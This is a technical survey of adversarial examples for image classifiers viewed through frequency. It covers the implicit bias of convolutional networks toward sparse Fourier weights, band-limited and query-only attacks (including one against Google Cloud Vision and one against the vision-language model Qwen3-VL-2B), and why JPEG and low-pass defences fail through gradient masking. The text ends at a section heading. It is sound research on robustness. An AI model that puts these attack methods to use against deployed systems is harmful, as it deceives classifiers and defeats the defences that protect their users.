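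Sensitivity to particular frequencies also depends on how a network turns the output of its convolutional layers into class scores. In a linear network that ends in a fully connected layer, each score is a weighted sum w·x of the input x. The perturbation that changes the score most is proportional to w, which can contain any mixture of waves. ResNets instead average each channel over all positions before the last layer. In a linear network with wrap-around edges and no strides, this average would remove every wave except the constant one. The sensitivity of real ResNets to other waves must therefore depend on their nonlinear steps, their strides or how they handle edges.

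### Fully connected networks and small kernels

To see whether convolution was responsible, Tsuzuku and Sato made the same maps for a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each unit in its first layer has a separate weight for every pixel, so nothing in the design favours waves. On most datasets the perceptron had no sensitive spots, and it resisted single waves better than the convolutional networks did. The result fits the architectural account, but it concerns only waves, and a perceptron may be just as fragile in other directions.

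The eigenvector argument does not explain why the sensitive frequencies cluster, since each frequency could have an unrelated gain. Tsuzuku and Sato attribute the clusters to small kernels. They trained single convolutional layers with 3 by 3 kernels to respond as strongly as possible to one chosen wave in a 32 by 32 image, then fed them all the other waves. The layers responded similarly to waves of similar frequency.

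A wide kernel can pick out one frequency and ignore its neighbours, but a small one can't, because moving to the next frequency has more effect on weights farther from the kernel's centre. In a kernel three pixels wide, the outer weights are one pixel from the centre. Moving to the next frequency shifts the phase of their contributions to the gain by 11 degrees, which changes the gain by at most a fifth of the two weights' combined size. In a kernel as wide as the image, some weights are 16 pixels from the centre, and the same step reverses the sign of their contributions.

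### What gradient descent adds

The eigenvector argument holds for any weights, so it cannot predict which frequencies a trained network will use. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) analyses how training selects the weights. The simplest convolutional network it studies has one convolutional layer, with a kernel as wide as the input, followed by a fully connected output. The network has no nonlinear steps, so it computes a weighted sum w·x, as a plain linear classifier does. If one linear classifier separates the training data into two classes, infinitely many usually do, and the training method determines which one results.

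Let p and q be the weights of the two layers. By the eigenvector argument, the Fourier coefficients of the combined weights are products, with magnitudes |ŵ_k| = |p̂_k||q̂_k|. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that gradient descent tends towards the separating classifier that needs the smallest ‖p‖² + ‖q‖², when all classifiers are scaled to have the same smallest margin on the training data. For two numbers with a given product, the sum of squares is smallest when they are equal, so the cheapest way to produce ŵ_k costs 2|ŵ_k|. Adding up the frequencies gives

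$$\min\big(\|p\|_2^2+\|q\|_2^2\big)=2\sum_k|\hat w_k|=2\|\hat w\|_1$$

Keeping the sum of the Fourier coefficients' magnitudes small favours classifiers with few non-zero coefficients. For example, the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) have the same Euclidean length, but the magnitudes of their Fourier coefficients add up to 2 and 4, and the convolutional network's penalties are 4 and 8. In a fully connected linear network of any depth, the two have the same penalty because it depends only on Euclidean length.

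More convolutional layers strengthen the bias. With L layers in total, the penalty on each coefficient is L|ŵ_k|^(2/L), so with three layers the total penalty is 4.8 for the first set of weights and 12 for the second. Beyond two layers, however, Gunasekar and colleagues prove only that training approaches a stationary point of this penalty, which need not be its minimum. Even for two layers, they assume that the loss is exponential and falls to zero, that the weights and gradients converge in direction, and that the phases of the Fourier coefficients converge.

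### From few frequencies to robustness

Faghri and colleagues show what this bias means for robustness using duality, which pairs each limit on perturbations with a norm of the weights. Suppose an attacker may change every Fourier coefficient of an image by at most ε. The worst such perturbation δ changes a linear score by ε‖ŵ‖₁. Each of its coefficients has magnitude ε and a phase aligned with that of the corresponding ŵ_k.

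If the two classes are labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a training image x_i keeps its correct label under every allowed perturbation exactly when y_i(w·x_i) > ε‖ŵ‖₁. Multiplying w by a positive constant changes no labels, so w can be scaled so that the smallest y_i(w·x_i) is 1. All training images then keep their correct labels for any ε below 1/‖ŵ‖₁. The classifier with the smallest Fourier sum ‖ŵ‖₁ therefore has the largest limit on ε, and gradient descent approaches this classifier in the two-layer convolutional network.

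This can be true even though convolutional networks have been found to be unusually sensitive to single waves, as a training set of two rows shows. One row is (10, 20, 30, 40) and the other is its negative, and they have opposite labels. The Fourier coefficients of the first row have magnitudes 50, 14.1, 10 and 14.1. The two-layer convolutional network learns to use only the largest coefficient, so it weights all four pixels equally. The fully connected network learns weights proportional to the row itself. The table shows how large a perturbation must be to bring the score to zero.

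| Limit on the perturbation | Convolutional | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change, all Fourier coefficients | 50 | 34 |
| Change to one Fourier coefficient | 50 | 60 |
| Euclidean length | 50 | 54.8 |
| Largest change, all pixels | 25 | 30 |

The convolutional classifier uses only one of the four coefficients, so changing the other three has no effect. This bias makes it more robust than the fully connected classifier to perturbations that change all four coefficients, but less robust to perturbations that change only the one it uses. It is also slightly less robust to pixel changes and to perturbations measured by Euclidean length.

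Faghri and colleagues checked their result on random inputs of 100 numbers each. A two-layer linear convolutional network slowly approached the best possible robustness, but a small gap remained, which they suggest may be due to limited training time. Penalizing the Fourier sum directly reached the optimum. The theory and this test concern robustness at the training examples, so they don't guarantee robustness on new images.

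### Why the result does not carry over to deep networks

The duality argument uses the same weights w for every image. In a nonlinear network the gradient takes their place, and it varies between images and can vary within the perturbation budget. Faghri and colleagues show that a version of the argument still holds if the network is linear in a small neighbourhood of each training image. Outside that neighbourhood the gradient can be a poor guide to the network's behaviour, and the formula may then overstate the network's robustness.

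They also saw a sign of the difference in practice. In linear models, a very small penalty on the right norm of the weights is enough for maximal robustness. But when they trained deep networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, which penalises changes in the prediction under attack, robustness fell as they reduced the penalty.

In networks with three or more layers, the quantity that training tends to reduce is no longer a norm, so reducing it does not maximise robustness to a matching set of perturbations.

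Kernel size may matter more, because practical networks rarely use kernels as wide as the image. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, calculate the smallest sum of squared weights R that a two-layer linear network needs to represent w. For D pixels, one input channel and a kernel with K weights, they prove

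$$2\sqrt{D/K}\,\|w\|_2\le R\le2\sqrt D\,\|w\|_2$$

With K = 1, R is proportional to Euclidean length, which is the same in every orthonormal basis, so it doesn't bias training towards few frequencies. With K = D, R is the Fourier sum again. The two bounds differ by a factor of √K, which is 3 for a 3 by 3 kernel and 32 for a kernel covering a 32 by 32 image. Small kernels can therefore create much less bias towards sparse Fourier weights. Adding more filters doesn't change R when the input has a single channel.

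A kernel of two weights can still favour a broad band. Its cost is

$$R=2\sqrt D\,\sqrt{\inf_{-1<\alpha<1}\sum_d\frac{|\hat w_d|^2}{1+\alpha\cos(2\pi d/D)}}$$

A positive α penalizes high frequencies more than low ones, and a negative α does the opposite. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite a related result that a classifier trained on a single example becomes a low-pass or high-pass filter, depending on the example.

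*Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks* (2021) extends the Fourier result to networks built on symmetries other than shifts, but also leaves nonlinear layers and small kernels as open problems.

### How the data select the band

Convolutional networks are biased towards using few frequencies, but which ones they use depends on the training data. In the example with two rows, the network used the constant wave because that wave was the largest component of the training data. If the two classes had differed only in a fine alternating pattern, the same training would have produced a classifier that used only that pattern.

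Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, but their classes do not necessarily differ there. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, cite earlier work in which CIFAR-10 models that relied on lower frequencies were less accurate. This suggests that fine detail in those images helps to separate the classes. The gradient profiles of Krishnamachari and colleagues peaked at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and at low ones on SVHN, which also suggests that the data influence which frequencies a network is sensitive to.

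Networks trained on the same images differ in the frequencies they are sensitive to, so the training data cannot fully explain the sensitivity. When Tsuzuku and Sato took the Fourier transform of perturbations from a one-step gradient attack, the pattern varied with both the architecture and the dataset.

### Separating architecture from data

Caro and colleagues trained small networks of several designs on each of five datasets and attacked them with PGD. For each network, they recorded the frequency below which half of the perturbation's energy lay. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, attacks on networks with small convolutional kernels produced higher-frequency perturbations than attacks on networks with full-width kernels. The results differed on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain little useful high-frequency information.

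They also trained networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 images with kernels from 3 to 32 pixels wide. The smaller the kernel, the larger the share of the learned weights' energy at high frequencies, and the effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one.

Another comparison separated the role of small kernels from that of weight sharing, which means using the same kernel at every position. Locally connected networks have equally small kernels but separate weights at each position. Their weights and perturbations had less high-frequency energy than those of the convolutional networks, so small kernels alone do not explain the effect.

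Caro and colleagues explain the role of kernel size with the uncertainty principle, by which a pattern confined to a few pixels must spread over many frequencies. The principle doesn't by itself explain a preference for high frequencies, since a kernel that averages three neighbouring pixels is also narrow but favours low ones. The explanation is more convincing when combined with the fact that low frequencies are strong in photographs. A network with wide kernels can be restricted to those frequencies, while small kernels also let through higher ones that the network can learn to use.

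*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, controlled the data directly by adding a random pattern to every CIFAR-10 training and test image. Each class had its own pattern, confined to one band of frequencies. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the deeper versions of the linear networks. Without the patterns, these networks scored about 40%.

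| Linear network | Low band | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100 | 46.4 | 41.2 |
| Convolutional, full-width kernels | 100 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| Locally connected | 100 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| Convolutional, small kernels | 100 | 94.2 | 98.5 |

Every network learned the low-frequency pattern, but only the one with small shared kernels made good use of the others. Since a single linear layer could use any of these patterns, the differences come from training and not from what the networks can represent. Because most training runs were short, the differences may reflect how fast each network learns as much as what it would eventually learn. Caro and colleagues also made the high-frequency patterns a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency ones, to match the strength of each band in the images.

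A second experiment tested the bias towards few frequencies, using class patterns that changed a random tenth of the Fourier coefficients. Linear networks reached 45% accuracy if fully connected, 80% with full-width kernels and 92% with small ones. Nonlinear networks reached 55%, 87% and 98% respectively. The theory of Gunasekar and colleagues would suggest that full-width kernels do better than full connection, and they also do better in nonlinear networks. The further gain from small kernels is harder to explain, because Jagadeesan and colleagues' bounds imply that small kernels have a weaker bias towards sparse Fourier weights than full-width ones.

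Learned weights and attacks are also less closely related than the theory implies. In a linear network with a single score, the most damaging perturbation of a given Euclidean length is proportional to the weights. But in the 2020 experiments, the rank correlation between the Fourier spectra of weights and perturbations was only 0.24 to 0.35 for linear networks and 0.28 to 0.50 for nonlinear ones. Caro and colleagues suggest that an attack needs only some of the features a network has learned.

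### Vision transformers

Vision transformers offer a further test because they contain little convolution. In the 2020 study, Caro and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with patches of 2, 4 and 8 pixels, and stopped training a ResNet-18 when it reached a similar accuracy of about 80%. PGD perturbations against every transformer had more low-frequency energy than those against the ResNet. Smaller patches led to higher-frequency perturbations, as smaller kernels do in convolutional networks.

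A transformer's first layer applies the same weights to every patch, which makes it a convolution with a stride equal to the patch size. When Caro and colleagues gave each patch its own weights, the perturbations moved to even lower frequencies. This is stronger evidence for the role of weight sharing than the comparison with the ResNet, because the rest of the network stayed the same.

The 2024 study also compared pretrained ImageNet models. Perturbations against purely convolutional models had the highest frequencies, and those against transformers had lower ones. Hybrids of the two fell in between, as did models built from multilayer perceptrons. Among the transformers, those with 32-pixel patches had lower-frequency perturbations than those with 8- or 16-pixel patches. Pretrained models can also differ in their training data and methods, so this comparison isolates the effect of architecture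 less well than the CIFAR-10 experiments do.

The transformers were also vulnerable, though to lower-frequency perturbations. In the 2020 study, PGD succeeded on at least 99.7% of CIFAR-10 test images against every network, whether convolutional, fully connected, locally connected or transformer. Avoiding convolution therefore moved the perturbations to other frequencies but did not stop the attack. The success rates are too close to 100% to rank the designs by robustness.

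## Pixel-bounded attacks restricted to a frequency band

An unrestricted attack shows which frequencies the search happened to use, but the network may be just as vulnerable at others. Researchers test this with band-limited attacks, which keep the usual limit on pixel changes but can use only chosen frequencies. These attacks fool ordinary networks at low frequencies as well as high ones, which is evidence against the assumption, once held by many researchers, that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise that a blurring filter would remove.

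### Adding a frequency filter to PGD

A band-limited version of PGD filters the gradient before each step. The attacker computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels, transforms it into coefficients, sets those outside the band to zero and transforms the result back:

$$g_B=T^{\top}(M\odot Tg)$$

Here T is an orthonormal transform, M has a one for every coefficient in the band and a zero for every other, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The attacker then takes a step and returns to the pixel budget. For a limit on the largest change and for a Euclidean limit, the updates are

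$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_B)\big),\qquad \delta\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\frac{g_B}{\|g_B\|_2}\Big)$$

Maiya and colleagues use the DCT and call their method DCT-PGD. Zhang, Luo and colleagues use the Fourier transform in the same way in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, a 2024 conference paper.

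The Euclidean version keeps the perturbation inside the band. Each step is a multiple of g_B, and the projection multiplies δ by a single number, so coefficients outside the band that start at zero remain zero.

The sign step can put energy back into frequencies that the filter removed. Suppose the band contains only the slowest non-constant cosine on a row of four pixels, with values 0.65, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.65. The sign step replaces them with 1, 1, −1 and −1, whose DCT coefficients are 0, 1.85, 0 and −0.77. About 15% of the energy is now in the fastest cosine, which the filter had excluded. On a longer row, the sign step turns a smooth wave into a square wave, and 19% of the energy goes to other frequencies, mostly three and five times the original one. If the band contains many waves, so that the filtered gradient's values roughly follow a bell curve, up to 36% of the energy can end up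 outside the band.

A "low-frequency" attack with a sign step may therefore succeed partly because of higher frequencies. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that the sign step moves energy outside the chosen band, but keep it so that their method works with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that need no hand-tuned step size. Clipping each pixel change to the limit also moves energy outside the band. Clipping pixels to their valid range has the same effect, even in the Euclidean version.

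*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) filters the perturbation itself, both during the search and at the end. This removes the leaked energy but can break the pixel limit. In the four-pixel example, filtering 1, 1, −1, −1 gives 1.21, 0.50, −0.50, −1.21, so the outer pixels exceed a limit of 1.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a version without the sign step or clipping. It divides the filtered gradient by its mean absolute value, so each step has a fixed average size. This keeps the perturbation in the band but limits the mean change instead of the largest change, which is about 1.57 times the mean for a single sine wave. Zhang and colleagues find the low-frequency perturbations from this version easier to see.

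### Low-frequency search without gradients

Low-frequency attacks were first used against classifiers that an attacker can only query with images. Such an attacker has no gradient and must try random changes, most of which are useless on ImageNet images. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, draw the random changes only from low DCT frequencies. They keep the lowest fraction r of the frequencies in each direction, so r = 1/8 leaves one coefficient in 64.

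When random noise of fixed Euclidean length was added to 1,000 ImageNet images, a ResNet-50 changed its label most often if the noise was restricted to low frequencies (r = 1/8) and least often if it was unrestricted. Directions that change the label are therefore more common among low frequencies.

But the most damaging directions may lie elsewhere. Guo and colleagues also gave the attacker full access to the network and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a small perturbation that changes the label. This table gives their results, with mean squared errors converted to Euclidean lengths.

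| Coefficients searched | Success rate, % | Typical length of perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (all) | 100 | 2.0 |
| 2,352 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 588 | 95.5 | 4.9 |
| 147 | 56.0 | 4.8 |

Guo and colleagues call the result for 2,352 coefficients near-optimal, but its perturbations are almost 60% longer than the unrestricted ones. Restricting the search is a handicap for an attacker with gradients, but the higher density of useful directions can outweigh this handicap when the attacker has no gradients.

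Two existing attacks needed fewer queries when restricted to low frequencies. The boundary attack uses only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, adds random noise, moves a little towards the original picture, and keeps the result if the label is still wrong. The median number of queries needed to shrink the perturbation to a length of 12.27 fell from 4,020 to 1,128. The NES attack uses the classifier's loss on many noisy copies of the image to estimate a gradient. When it had to produce a chosen wrong label, the median fell from 22,389 queries to 12,444. The medians cover successful runs only, though the low-frequency version of NES also succeeded slightly more often, on 98.6% of images against 94.7%.

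Part of the boundary attack's improvement comes from a change unrelated to frequency. The original version uses two queries per round, one after adding noise and one after moving towards the picture. Guo and colleagues kept the noise step fixed in their version, which reduced this to one. Without that change, the saving would be closer to twofold, about the same as for NES.

Guo and colleagues also tried the boundary attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. In their example, the attack changed a picture's top label from "dog breed" to "close-up". With the frequency restriction, the perturbation was fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries, while the unrestricted attack had not found a small enough perturbation after 8,000.

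### Smaller search space or better frequencies

Restricting an attack to low frequencies reduces the number of coefficients to search and changes which ones the attacker uses. Sharma and colleagues separated these effects by comparing four filters that kept equal numbers of DCT coefficients: the lowest frequencies, the highest, a middle band and a random selection. They tested filters of several sizes, including one that kept 18.3% of the coefficients, on ImageNet pictures of 299 by 299 pixels.

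Sharma and colleagues attacked 1,000 images using a version of PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next. The pixel limit was 16/255 when any wrong label counted as success and 32/255 when the attacker had to produce a chosen label. The low-frequency filter always did better than the other three, so a smaller search space can't explain its success. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and re-enlarging it, gave similar results to the low-frequency filter.

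How the band-restricted attacks compared with an unrestricted attack depended on the network. The undefended network was NASNet, and the main defended one was an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet. Sharma and colleagues also put preprocessors from the four best defences of a 2017 competition in front of the defended network.

| Target | Low-frequency attack compared with the unrestricted one |
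|---|---|
| Undefended, weights known | Less successful |
| Undefended, attack made on another undefended network | No better |
| Adversarially trained, weights known | Better with one step or a chosen label, about equal with ten steps and any wrong label |
| The same network behind a preprocessor the attacker ignores | Much better |
| Defended, attack made on other networks | Much better for any wrong label, but little success for a chosen one |

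The unrestricted attack can also use every low-frequency perturbation. So when the restricted attack does better against known weights, the unrestricted search must have missed some good perturbations. The filter helped when the attack had a single step or a hard target, which is when the search was most likely to miss them. Its advantage disappeared when the unrestricted attack had enough steps to succeed consistently.

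Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defended networks were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as the undefended one. The winning entry's preprocessor, a trained denoiser, did not change the low-frequency attack's success rate. The researchers leave open whether low-frequency robustness is harder to learn or whether adversarial training had produced too few low-frequency examples.

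In these tests, people could see the perturbations that used at most 18.3% of the coefficients but not the unrestricted ones, even though both had a pixel limit of 16/255.

The advantage did not extend to CIFAR-10. Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network with ten steps of PGD and a limit of 8/255, keeping only the lowest frequencies of the perturbation. The table gives success rates in per cent.

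| Coefficients kept per channel | Weights known | Attack made on another adversarially trained network | Attack made on an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (all) | 54.6 | 38.1 | 14.4 |
| 576 | 48.1 | 33.1 | 14.4 |
| 256 | 46.4 | 28.8 | 14.4 |
| 64 | 37.0 | 25.4 | 14.4 |
| 16 | 26.5 | 20.0 | 14.0 |

The network misclassifies 12.9% of clean images, and the success rates probably include those mistakes. If so, attacks computed on an ordinary network added almost no error at any setting, but attacks computed with knowledge of the target network's weights added about 14 percentage points even when limited to 16 coefficients per channel.

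### The case for high-frequency perturbations

The idea that adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency is based largely on experiments with CIFAR-10. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, ran four attacks on 200 CIFAR-10 images and measured the change in each DCT coefficient. All four attacks changed the middle and high frequencies most.

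However, they divided each change by the size of the original coefficient, and high-frequency coefficients in photographs are small. If an attack adds 0.1 to every coefficient, a low-frequency coefficient of 10 changes by 1% and a high-frequency coefficient of 0.05 changes by 200%. Random pixel noise would produce much the same result.

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They prove that the sum of the absolute pixel changes is at least as large as the change in the lowest Fourier coefficient, and infer that an attacker who wants small pixel changes should avoid low frequencies. But the same bound holds for every coefficient of the unscaled DFT:

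$$|\Delta X_k|=\Big|\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\delta_n\,e^{-2\pi ikn/N}\Big|\le\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}|\delta_n|$$

Each exponential has magnitude one, whatever k is, so the inequality gives no reason to prefer high frequencies.

Yin and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10 test images, kept the perturbations that caused mistakes, and plotted their average Fourier magnitudes without dividing by those of the original images. For an ordinarily trained network, the perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies. They are high-frequency by the paper's definition, which compares a perturbation with natural images, but an even spread doesn't show a preference for fine patterns, because most coefficients are not low-frequency. In the 224 by 224 images of Guo and colleagues, the low-frequency band with r = 1/8 covers one coefficient in 64, so an even spectrum has 98% of its energy outside that band.

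In *High-frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks*, Wang (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and split test images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. For about 600 images, the network gave the high-frequency part the same label as the whole image and the low-frequency part a different one, although only the low-frequency part looks like the original to a person. Wang's explanation is that some fine patterns happen to correlate with the labels in any finite dataset, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent a network from relying on them.

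Wang also found that an adversarially trained network had smoother kernels, meaning that neighbouring weights differed less. Smooth kernels respond weakly to high frequencies. Wang tried smoothing an ordinary network's kernels by adjusting the trained weights, filtering them, and penalising differences between neighbouring weights during training. The gains in robustness were marginal, which suggests that smooth kernels are not its main source. He concludes that high-frequency patterns are one cause of adversarial vulnerability but not the only one.

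Early defences seemed to support the stronger claim, because JPEG compression and blurring remove fine detail and both stopped many attacks at first. Maiya and colleagues think this success entrenched the assumption, and note that most experiments used CIFAR-10. Such defences look much less convincing on larger images.

### Other networks and larger images

When Yin and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the perturbations were instead concentrated at low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of natural images. These perturbations still caused mistakes, so an adversarial perturbation need not be high-frequency, even on CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues add that perturbation statistics are not a well-defined property of a network, because they also depend on how the attacker builds the perturbation.

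To compare datasets, Maiya and colleagues ran PGD on the validation images of CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, took the gradient of the highest class score with respect to the perturbation, and averaged the gradient's DCT over the images. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the gradient was strongest at high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted it towards low ones. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, it was already strongest at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated it further. The pattern was the same for VGG-16 as for ResNet-18, and it also held under a Euclidean attack.

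These maps show which frequencies the score is sensitive to, and these can differ from the frequencies where the perturbation has its energy. Maiya and colleagues call the two spectra proportional, but a sign step breaks that relation because it changes every pixel by the same magnitude. They also adjusted the colours by histogram equalisation, which spreads them evenly over the range of values, so the maps rank the frequencies but do not show how large the differences are.

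For a more direct test, they ran DCT-PGD on each of the 64 block-DCT frequencies separately and recorded the remaining accuracy. High-frequency attacks did the most damage to the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and low-frequency attacks did the most damage to the adversarially trained one. On the two larger datasets, the ordinary and adversarially trained networks were most vulnerable at similar frequencies, and adversarial training raised the remaining accuracy across the spectrum. Attacks on wider bands with AutoAttack gave the same trends. Because these attacks include the sign step, some of the damage attributed to each frequency may come from perturbations at other frequencies.

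The improvement across the spectrum seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues, who found adversarially trained ImageNet networks about as weak as undefended ones at low frequencies. But Maiya and colleagues trained their own networks and attacked them at 4/255, while Sharma and colleagues attacked a 2017 network at 16/255 or more. A network can withstand a low-frequency attack at 4/255 and still fail against one at 16/255.

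Maiya and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which Wang and colleagues had deleted one frequency at a time from CIFAR-10 images and measured the change in the class score. Adversarial training moved the important frequencies from high to low. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, low frequencies were already the most important before adversarial training. Maiya and colleagues conclude that the frequencies of adversarial examples depend on the dataset, and that adversarial examples are neither a low-frequency nor a high-frequency phenomenon.

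Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary pre-trained ImageNet network in eight Fourier bands, each 15 frequencies wide, and found it vulnerable in all of them. Its accuracy fell from 73.2% on clean images to 17.5% under attacks in the lowest band, and to between 3.0% and 6.8% under attacks in the other seven. The smaller drop in the lowest band may partly reflect how few coefficients the attacker can change there, since the band from 75 to 90 contains about 11 times as many.

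### Why low-pass filters and JPEG fail as defences

Removing high frequencies does help against ordinary image damage. When Yin and colleagues put a low-pass filter in front of a CIFAR-10 network, its average accuracy on a set of common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, rose from 77% to 83%. However, accuracy on clean images fell from 96% to 92%, and accuracy on foggy images also fell.

Unlike noise or blur, an attacker can adapt to the filter. Yin and colleagues found their ordinary network sensitive to perturbations at all but the lowest frequencies, so removing the high ones still leaves many that an attacker can exploit. They therefore expect JPEG compression, and any other method based on removing high frequencies, to fail against worst-case perturbations.

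Training on filtered images doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues retrained MobileNetV1, a small convolutional network, on ImageNet images containing only low frequencies, then attacked it with PGD restricted to the same band. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Frequencies kept | Ordinary network, attacked in the band | Retrained network, filtered clean images | Retrained network, attacked in the band |
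|---|---|---|---|
| 0–45 | 1.3 | 70.6 | 0.2 |
| 0–25 | 5.0 | 66.5 | 0.2 |
| 0–15 | 17.5 | 58.6 | 0.3 |
| 0–5 | 50.6 | 34.9 | 0.7 |

The retrained networks had less robust accuracy than the ordinary one in every row. A network that must classify with fewer frequencies depends more on them, which may make it more sensitive to changes in them. The figures may exaggerate this effect, because the attack appears to be the version with a sign step, which leaks energy to higher frequencies, where the retrained networks were also highly vulnerable. When Zhang and colleagues attacked only the frequencies missing from training, accuracy fell below 1% in all four cases.

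Testing a filter with an attack that ignores it can greatly overstate the filter's protection. Suppose a linear classifier has weights of length one, with 4% of their energy at low frequencies, and a filter in front of it passes only those frequencies. An attacker who ignores the filter perturbs the image along the full set of weights. The filter removes most of this perturbation, so a perturbation of length one changes the score by only 0.04. If the attacker instead takes the gradient through the filter, the chain rule leaves only low frequencies in the gradient. A perturbation of length one along this gradient passes through the filter intact and changes the score by 0.2.

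JPEG causes a further difficulty because it rounds coefficients. A rounded value usually stays the same when its input changes slightly, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. This is called gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but the usual search cannot find them. Wang found that filtering the input stopped most attacks at a high rate, but attributes this to gradient masking and does not consider filtering a solution.

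An attack that uses no gradients can test whether a defence has only hidden them, but such an attack can also fail against a model that is not robust. Guo and colleagues ran the boundary attack, which needs no gradients, against a ResNet-50 behind JPEG compression at quality 75, and against one behind a filter that reduced each colour value to 3 bits. With ordinary random noise, the attack made no progress against either, because the defences removed or rounded away the fine random changes that the search relied on. With low-frequency noise, it succeeded against both, reaching an average squared error of about 0.001 within 30,000 queries without knowing which defence was in use.

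Maiya and colleagues argue that filtering experiments alone cannot show that an attack depends on high frequencies. If removing high frequencies stops an attack, the natural control is to remove low frequencies instead. But low frequencies carry much of the information about the label, so the network fails without them even when there is no attack. Band-limited attacks avoid this problem because they restrict the frequencies of the perturbation without filtering the image.

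### Tests from 2026

Early in 2026, *Same Answer, Different Representations* extended band-limited attacks to Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. The attack was PGD with a pixel limit of 8/255, tested on 400 multiple-choice questions. It applies the filter after the sign step and then clips the perturbation to the pixel limit, which can return a little energy to the excluded frequencies.

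| Attack | Attack success rate, % | Answers changed, % |
|---|---|---|
| All frequencies | 81.25 | 95.25 |
| Low frequencies only | 79.00 | 95.50 |
| High frequencies only | 82.25 | 94.75 |

An attack can change a wrong answer into the right one, which may explain why the success rate is lower than the share of changed answers. The differences between the bands are too small to rank them. With 400 questions, each success rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and nearly every answer changed in all three cases. Either band is enough to fool this undefended model, and showing which is weaker would require a smaller pixel limit.

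In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether the frequencies in a network's adversarial perturbations explain its robustness. They studied ResNet-18 networks trained on 50 ImageNet classes with "neural guidance", an extra training goal that makes a network's internal representation of an image resemble recorded activity in part of the human visual cortex. Guidance from later stages of visual processing makes the networks more robust to PGD.

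They took the Fourier transform of successful PGD perturbations at 4/255 and compared the share of energy in each octave across ten guided and control networks, relative to an unguided one. The more robust networks had a larger share between 28 and 56 cycles per image, a band that earlier work had found critical for human object recognition. The rank correlation between the share in this band and robustness was 0.98. The correlation was 0.87 for the share below 3.5 cycles and −0.81 for the share in the highest octave, from 56 to 112 cycles.

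The correlations suggest that moving a network towards the favoured frequencies would make it robust. Shao and colleagues tried this by scrambling the phases outside a chosen band in 30% or 50% of the training images, which makes those frequencies useless for recognising objects. The perturbation spectra moved as intended, but robustness did not follow:

| Frequencies left intact in the altered images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
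|---|---|
| The band important to people | Lower |
| Low frequencies | Equal or slightly higher |
| One of these two bands in each altered image | Lower |

The low-frequency networks had much larger shifts in their spectra than the guided ones but gained much less robustness. In the reverse experiment, scrambling only the band important to people reduced robustness, but less than scrambling only the lowest frequencies did. Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequencies is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations rather than the main reason for the robustness.

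The way they measured the spectra may also explain some of the original correlation. The shares must add up to 100%, so a network that becomes less fragile at high frequencies will have a larger share at other frequencies even if nothing else about it changes. The training experiments are stronger evidence than the correlations, though they cover one small architecture and one main way of shifting its frequencies. Shao and colleagues note that other work did improve robustness by putting a fixed low-pass layer in front of a network. Such a layer also alters the gradients the attack uses, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain is real.

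*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* shows a similar gap between a classifier's robustness and the spectrum of the perturbations against it. The paper trains a linear classifier on the internal features of a frozen diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. On CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations against this classifier have less high-frequency content than those against an ordinary network, and their spectrum resembles that of perturbations against an adversarially trained network. Feature extraction normally adds random noise to the image, which could interfere with a gradient attack, so the test uses fixed noise. With fixed noise, the classifier withstands small perturbations better than an ordinary network does, but it needs adversarial training to compete with robust networks at larger ones.

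## Attacks whose limit is set on the coefficients

A band-limited attack restricts which frequencies may change but still measures the change in pixels. A coefficient-bounded attack limits how much each coefficient may change and sets no pixel limit. It can alter a few pixels strongly but can't put much energy into any single wave. Several classifiers that withstand pixel attacks fairly well do much worse against coefficient-bounded ones.

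### PGD on the coefficients

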